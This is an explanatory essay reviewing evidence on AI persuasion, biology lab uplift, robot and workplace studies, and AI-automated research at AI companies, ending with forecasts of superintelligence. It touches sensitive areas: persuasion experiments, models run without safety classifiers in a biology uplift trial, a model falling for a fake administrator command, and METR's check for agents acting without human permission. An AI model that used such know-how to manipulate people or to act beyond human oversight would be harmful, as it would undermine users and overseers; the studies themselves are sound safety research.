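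Some research during elections is still possible. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of how text messages from friends affected turnout in the 2018 US midterms, and they note that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. A researcher could ask such a campaign to have its AI, openly labelled as such, contact voters in random order. The campaign would be trying to persuade people anyway, so the study would add little influence. But it would measure only the effects of what that campaign was willing to do in public.

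### What a one-point effect costs to detect

A field experiment also needs a very large sample. Suppose half of the control group votes for a candidate, and researchers want to detect an AI that raises this to 51%. With a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

The two groups together would need about 78,000 people. Paying each of them for 14 minutes at £12 an hour, the rate participants earned in the 2026 experiments, would cost about £220,000, not counting any follow-up survey. If the AI had a one-point effect, the experiment would also change about 390 votes, enough to decide some local elections. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to trust people's reports of how they voted or compare whole districts.

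Detecting a ten-point effect would take only about 385 people per group. But the average effect shrinks when most people ignore the message. If an AI moved votes by ten points among those who replied, and only one in ten replied, the average effect across everyone contacted would be one point, and each group would again need about 39,000 people. Researchers could avoid much of this increase by offering the control group a conversation about something else and comparing only the people who replied. If both invitations attracted similar people, researchers would need to contact about 3,850 people per group.

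### Substitutes for a field experiment

When field experiments are restricted, researchers usually study paid participants instead. These studies give good estimates of what happens when someone listens to a persuader, but payment guarantees attention that a campaign would have to win. Unlike voters, participants also rarely hear from the other side straight afterwards. People in the 2025 experiments kept talking well beyond the two required turns, so their engagement wasn't completely artificial. But those who sign up for paid studies may be more willing than others to discuss politics with a stranger.

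Language models playing people with different backgrounds could stand in for voters, which would remove most of the cost and the ethical problems. These simulated voters are only useful if they respond as real people do. There is reason to doubt this, because models playing war-game advisers rarely disagreed and models playing Diplomacy fell for a fake administrator command.

A model trained on real reactions can do better. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose among at least 12 possible replies. This increased the effect on real participants by 2.3 points for open-source models, but by only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. Such a model can help pick promising messages, but researchers still need to test them on people. It can also be used to make AI more persuasive. The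 UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

Donation tasks measure behaviour directly, and participants can consent to them without anyone else bearing the consequences. But the stakes are low, and success at raising money for a well-liked charity may not predict success at changing a vote. Researchers could raise the stakes by using larger sums or asking people to give up their own time.

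A panel of volunteers who agree to occasional persuasion attempts over a year could come closer to ordinary life than a single session. Researchers would not tell them when the attempts would happen or what they would be about, and could measure their opinions in separate surveys. They would explain everything at the end and avoid upcoming elections. A panel would also show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate and whether members learn to resist persuasion. Its main weaknesses are that volunteers may be unusually open to persuasion, regular surveys may make them think harder about their views, and some will drop out. The follow-up of the 2026 experiments suggests dropout would be manageable, since about 69% of the participants in the first three experiments came back.

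### Exposure and everyday assistants

Even a perfect estimate of persuasiveness would not show how much AI changes public opinion. As a rough approximation,

average shift in the population = share of people who have the conversation × average effect on them

If 2% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, the average shift is 0.2 points. Making the AI 50% more persuasive would raise this to 0.3, while reaching 20% of voters instead would raise it to 2. Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of survey experiments, has argued that exposure to digital messages varies far more than their persuasiveness does and so matters more for mass persuasion. On this view, whether people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI about policy matters more than the AI's lead over debate champions.

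This is a good argument about campaign chatbots, which have to compete for attention, but it applies less well to personal assistants, which already have it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that makes an assistant could influence many of these people by choosing which positions the assistant will argue for.

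Frequent use could also offset fading. If each conversation moved someone 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, one conversation a month would eventually keep the person between about 7 and 17 points from their original view. That calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has shown, and that the assistant is trying to persuade. The models in these experiments had instructions to argue for one side, while an assistant answering a question about tax policy usually has no such instructions. People may also use several assistants that lean in different directions.

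An AI company could measure the effect by randomly changing how its assistant discusses an issue, and it could easily find 78,000 users. Facebook did something similar when it altered people's news feeds to see whether their moods changed. It faced wide criticism in 2014 and later admitted it had conducted the study the wrong way. A company could run the same kind of test with consenting users on an issue that was not about to go to a vote.

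## Physical skill and know-how that is not written down

Building a laser takes manual work, parts and a good deal of know-how that may not be written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists acquire this know-how. His findings help explain what tests of AI in the physical world need to measure.

### Copying the TEA laser

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser it had kept secret for two years. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how seven British laboratories tried to make their own.

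Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed and led to more visits and calls.

Some authors left important details out of their written accounts to protect their lead. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove its authors succeeded, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it." In other cases, the builders did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant, and only someone with previous experience recognised that it mattered.

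Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. But a third had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and a fourth had built one with electrodes made from aluminium banister rail.

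The study covers one device and a few laboratories, and Collins does not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published papers. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. But when an American laboratory decided to follow it, its staff first phoned the authors to check the measurements.

Only some of this missing knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense, meaning know-how that people cannot fully put into words. The rest was secret or had gone unnoticed. The difference matters for AI because a language model may have learned an unpublished trick from an online forum, but it has much less to draw on if nobody has ever described it.

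Know-how reached new laboratories either through advice or through people who moved there and did the work. An AI system could in principle either advise people or do the physical work itself. To test whether it can pass know-how to a person, researchers measure *uplift*, the improvement in people's results with AI help compared with a control group without it. To test whether it can act on the physical world, they let the AI control a machine and score what the machine does.

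### Written tests of laboratory know-how

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the correct ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

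This is good evidence that the model knew a lot about practical virology, but the format gives test-takers help they wouldn't get in a laboratory. An expert has already described the problem in technical terms, and the list of statements suggests what to consider. If a similar question about a faulty laser had mentioned the transformer, the physicists might have checked it. The experts also weren't allowed to ask colleagues, as they usually would for this kind of advice, so the human baseline is probably lower than what experts achieve at work.

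Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with biology tasks. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Participants with access to the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. However, the models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so a model's own score doesn't show how useful it will be to the person using it. Participants did all the tasks on a computer and didn't have to carry out any experiments.

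### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

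Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. To keep the grading blind, coordinators mixed coded samples from both groups before passing them to the assessors.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79. The uncertainty in such a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. An approximate formula for the standard error of its logarithm is

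√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The largest terms, 1/4 and 1/5, come from the nine people who finished. The formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 2.8, and the more exact method that Hong and colleagues used gives 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, a large harmful effect, or AI more than doubling the success rate. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would have given an interval of about 0.53 to 1.18, ruling out a large benefit.

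The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial was unlikely to detect even a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. In a separate survey, experts and superforecasters were also too optimistic, predicting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

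To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the probability that AI provides some benefit is 85.5%. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been, because the researchers turned to this model after so few people finished.

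Other results also point to a modest benefit. More people in the AI group grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The trial suggests that these models probably helped beginners a little, but gave them far less than the fourfold advantage that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks.

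Participants' experience suggests why. The models gave them useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, a mistake a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Video may provide part of what the laser builders got from visiting one another, because it shows a procedure instead of describing it.

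The trial also provides little evidence about current models. Most of the models used date from mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. People may have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A repeat with newer models would be more informative if more participants had enough time to finish.

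### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

Hong and colleagues wanted to study a potentially dangerous ability, making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Letting beginners practise on a dangerous virus would have been unacceptable even with their consent, because an accident could have harmed people outside the study. The researchers therefore used a harmless virus instead and split the work into separate exercises, which participants never combined into a complete project.

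A good stand-in requires the same skills as the real task, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, so their success rate may overstate what a beginner could achieve alone. The trial may also understate AI's usefulness if models are especially helpful with the parts it left out. People have probably published more tutorials about harmless work than about dangerous work, so the internet group may have needed AI less than it would have for the real task.

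Researchers cannot directly check whether a harmless task is a good stand-in for a dangerous one without also running the dangerous task, which the stand-in is meant to avoid. They could instead measure how much AI helps people with several harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one in different ways. If AI helped about equally with all of them, it would be more reasonable to expect similar help with the dangerous task.

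### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helps non-experts with robotics. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams of four and gave one team access to Claude. Both teams tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. They first steered it with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally tried to make it fetch the ball without human steering.

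The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other team completed six and took about twice as long on the tasks that both finished. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot's sensors, partly because some of the advice online was wrong. The other team believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But once it had connected, it took less time than the team with Claude to write a program to steer the robot.

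This is weak evidence of uplift because there were only two teams. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have had a 50% chance of coming out ahead. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed the other team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on AI.

In a sequel, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three runs. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without Claude 361. Less than a year earlier, in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone had got stuck connecting to the robot.

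Robotics experts would have been a tougher human baseline than beginners with one day to work. The tasks that Opus 4.7 completed were also mostly software tasks. It still failed to fetch the ball, because it could move the robot behind the ball but could not push the ball accurately. People steering by hand could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

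Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a similar pattern with a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, which ran the test, divided the job into five simulated tasks and used programs its staff had written with AI help as the baseline. Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat the baseline on four of the five tasks, but its average performance did so on only three. It was worst at turning videos of the office into an accurate 3D model. When Claude flew a real drone, it followed the person more closely than the baseline program did, but it could not navigate between rooms and flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

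In a job with many steps, a single failure can ruin all the work that follows. If each of five steps succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, the whole job would succeed only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time.

### Delivering the butter

Many robots divide control between a language model, which plans, and a second system, which turns the plan into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning. It gave language models control of a small wheeled robot that had a camera and a map but no arms, and asked them to deliver butter to someone in an office.

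For the human baseline, three people used a web page to steer the same robot, with the same tools as the models and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building. This makes the comparison unusually fair, because the robot's physical limits applied to both the humans and the models. The table shows the success rates of the three best models and the humans.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
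|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route as a series of short moves | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

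Each model tried each task five times, so Gemini succeeded 12 times out of 30 and Claude 11 times. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but both clearly did worse than the humans. The models often failed at things few people would think to explain. For example, one robot went back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. In other tests, a model drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels.

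Success rates also don't show everything that happened. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to luck, because it kept aiming straight through walls until the robot happened to drift around a corner. On the butter task, Claude suspected the right bag but got lost trying to get a closer look, which counted as a failure just like a wrong answer. These models are from 2025, and Claude's progress in Project Fetch suggests that newer ones might do better, at least on the tasks that depend less on understanding people.

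### Why robot tests are hard to repeat

Testers can't give every robot exactly the same scene, as they can give every language model exactly the same question. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a cup a few centimetres out of place may be easier or harder to grasp. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) also point to differences in lighting between sites and in how manufacturers build individual robots, and to the work of maintaining a large fleet. Wear can bias a comparison too. If a gripper slowly loosens over a month of testing, the system tested last will look worse than it is.

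RoboArena compares *policies*, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. A tester at one of seven universities receives two policies without knowing which they are, arranges a scene and chooses a task. The tester then runs both policies, one after the other, from nearly the same starting position and decides which did better. Each comparison happens on one robot in one place, so conditions can differ greatly between sites.

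Atreya and colleagues collected 612 of these comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they had testers run the other five policies on each task, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts. At an assumed five minutes per attempt, including putting the objects back, that would take about 360 hours. The rankings from RoboArena's paired comparisons were closer to this full ranking than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. However, the full ranking used the same tasks and scenes as the paired comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage. Varied scenes are still valuable because a policy that works on one familiar table may fail on another.

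Like GDPval-AA, RoboArena compares AI systems only with one another, so it can't show how close any of them comes to human performance. People could provide a baseline by controlling the same arms remotely, as they did with the robot in Butter-Bench.

Simulation makes it easy to reset a scene exactly, but it can remove difficulties that matter in the real world. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) paused some of their simulations while language models decided what to do next. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a real robot would fall over between commands.

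Scores also depended as much on the robot and the way the model controlled it as on the model itself. When models moved a simulated arm directly, the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks and many completed none. Models did much better when they supervised a policy already trained to control the arm, but that policy usually did better still without supervision. A good score for the combined system may therefore mostly reflect the policy's skill, so testers need to report how the policy does alone.

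A robot that succeeds reliably in a test may still not be worth using. Anthropic's index of US job tasks suggests that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3%.

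## Field studies of AI in real workplaces

A field study measures what people and AI produce together in real jobs. The result depends on the model's ability, how skilled people are at using it, whether they change their habits, and how fast their colleagues can check and use the work. If a model writes a day's worth of code in an hour but approval still takes two weeks, the project will finish only slightly sooner.

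Field studies differ mainly in how well they show what would have happened without AI. A randomised trial is the strongest design, because chance decides who uses AI or which tasks they use it for, so other differences tend to average out. A before-and-after comparison follows people who chose when to start using AI, and researchers have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. A company's report on its own work is usually the weakest, because it often has no comparison group and nobody outside the company can check it. Much of the recent evidence comes from software development, where programmers' tools record every change to the code.

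### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

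In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. People can therefore be wrong about whether AI saves them time, which makes surveys of users poor evidence of productivity. The slowdown itself is mostly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much since then.

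In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results from more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

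Both of the later estimates point to a speed-up, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR also considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

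A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI saves 1 hour on each of six tasks and 8 hours on each of the other four. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the measured saving will be only 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

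Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. It concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

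The problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because the people who benefit most will be the least willing to give it up. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part. Some developers also work on something else while an agent runs, so they can't easily say how long each task took.

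### Business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Randomised trials of strategic advice are much rarer. In one, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya business advice from an AI and compared their later revenues and profits with those of a control group. They found no clear effect on average, but the advice seemed to help owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were weaker.

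Measuring profits avoids the usual reliance on expert opinion in testing strategic judgment, and comparing many businesses at once avoids the usual wait for one strategist to make hundreds of decisions. But the result also depends on the owners, who chose which questions to ask the AI and which advice to follow. The adviser ran on GPT-4, so the trial is weak evidence about the advice current models would give.

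### A company that tried to double its output

Before-and-after comparisons can cover far more people, because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The measure was *pull requests*, or proposed changes to shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

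The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used *difference-in-differences* to estimate AI's effect. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while coworkers whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 24, the developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the coworkers' by 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase.

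The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The later gain is less certain because productive developers may use AI more.

The estimated effect also depends on the statistical method. In a simple model, adopting AI has an average effect of 42%. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is plausible, but the 2.09 figure is not an estimate of what AI caused.

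The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Bug fixes increased even more, but the researchers could not tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found no benefit.

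### What lies between code and useful software

A pull request is only useful if someone checks it and it becomes part of software that people want. At the company, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet.

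The evidence from public AI research code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of it. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% even before agents were in use.

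In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopt AI just as they start a big project could still bias the results. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to programming tools that don't use AI and confirmed that the matched developers had followed similar trends before adoption.

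The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

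Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which can't release software directly, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to *weak links*, meaning stages that still depend on human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all, and higher values mean that they can replace each other more easily. For a single stage with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

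output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, both relative to their starting levels. If A doubles and H stays at 1, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%. In this simplified example, producing more code soon becomes almost worthless unless people can also review and release more of it.

Even released software may not be useful to anyone. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find an audience; the data are consistent with either explanation. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

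### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies are probably the most important workplaces for forecasting AI progress, but most of the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

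Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

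Even if the ratings are accurate, the 26% figure doesn't show how much faster research is going. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. But the share could also rise without any work moving from people to AI. Suppose employees still complete 100 tasks a week themselves, and Claude does another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude would then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. Those extra tasks might be very valuable or hardly matter.

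Human checking limits the gains here too. In June, The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The index also measures who does the work, not how good the decisions are, unlike Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggested next steps with its researchers' choices.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI based this conclusion on its own metrics. OpenAI does not say what success rate a system would need to qualify, so outsiders could not repeat the assessment even if they had the data.

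The figures it does give are mostly about activity. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown considerably too. An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is consistent with a system that works "under human direction", but suggests that the agents still needed a lot of supervision on tasks much shorter than a few days.

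High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because choosing a research direction takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's direct statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the only outside assessment to cover several companies at once. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Kanke cites this assessment as finding no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set its research agenda or budget.

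METR was mainly investigating whether agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and it depended on the companies for much of its information. The companies could withhold private details from the public report or withdraw from the assessment without METR announcing it, but they could not veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. The finding also predates most of the growth in Anthropic's index. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees.

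Neither arrangement would directly test research taste. A company might leave decisions about its research agenda to people out of caution, even if its agents could make them well, or hand them to the agents to save time, even if the agents chose badly.

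## How forecasts of AI's impact use these measures

A forecast of how much AI will speed up research needs an estimate for every part of the work, including the parts nobody has measured well. A small unmeasured part can affect the result more than everything else.

### The slowest fifth of the work

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast, while the other 20%, which consists of judgment, still goes at human speed. The whole then goes

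1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2/1) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. If the remaining 20% also doubles in speed, the figure becomes

1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2/2) ≈ 5.6

Doubling the speed of judgment would speed up research more than any further progress on the other 80% of the work, because research would go only five times as fast even if AI did that 80% instantly. A forecaster who knew only that AI speeds up judgment by somewhere between zero and tenfold would have to allow for an overall speed-up of 3.6 to 10 times. An error of a factor of two about the well-measured 80% would give a much narrower range, from 2.8 to 4.2 times.

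The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a lab with plenty of processors can partly make up for poor judgment by running more experiments. Forecasters therefore often treat research taste as a multiplier on computing power, as TasteVal does.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Research taste plays a central part in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI might take over AI research. The model first extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. After that, faster programming helps less and less, because experiments have to wait for processors. Progress then depends increasingly on how much the company learns from each experiment:

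research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the amount of experimentation that the available programming and computing power allow. Taste is the average value of an experiment. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a one-in-a-thousand researcher has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves as models become more capable, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. The resulting research makes AI software more efficient, which makes the next models more capable and improves their taste again.

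Better models get more out of each experiment, but ideas also get harder to find, so whether software progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If the improved models make each experiment 1.6 times as productive, the next doubling will take about 6% less time. If they make it only 1.3 times as productive, the next doubling will take about 15% longer.

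A *taste-only singularity* happens if, once AI has fully taken over AI research, better taste makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, without more computing power or better programming. Despite the name, growth in the model eventually slows as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

The project had no direct measurement of how quickly AI's research taste was improving, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other metrics. It also had to guess how good AI would be at selecting experiments when it reached a given time horizon. With the settings of Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, 38% of simulations produced a taste-only singularity. In his median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last.

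### Putting TasteVal's result into the model

TasteVal offers a measurement in place of this analogy. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the AI Futures Model, used settings that implied about 8 points per doubling. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their faster rate and ran 10,000 simulations.

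| | Kokotajlo's settings, August 2026 | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

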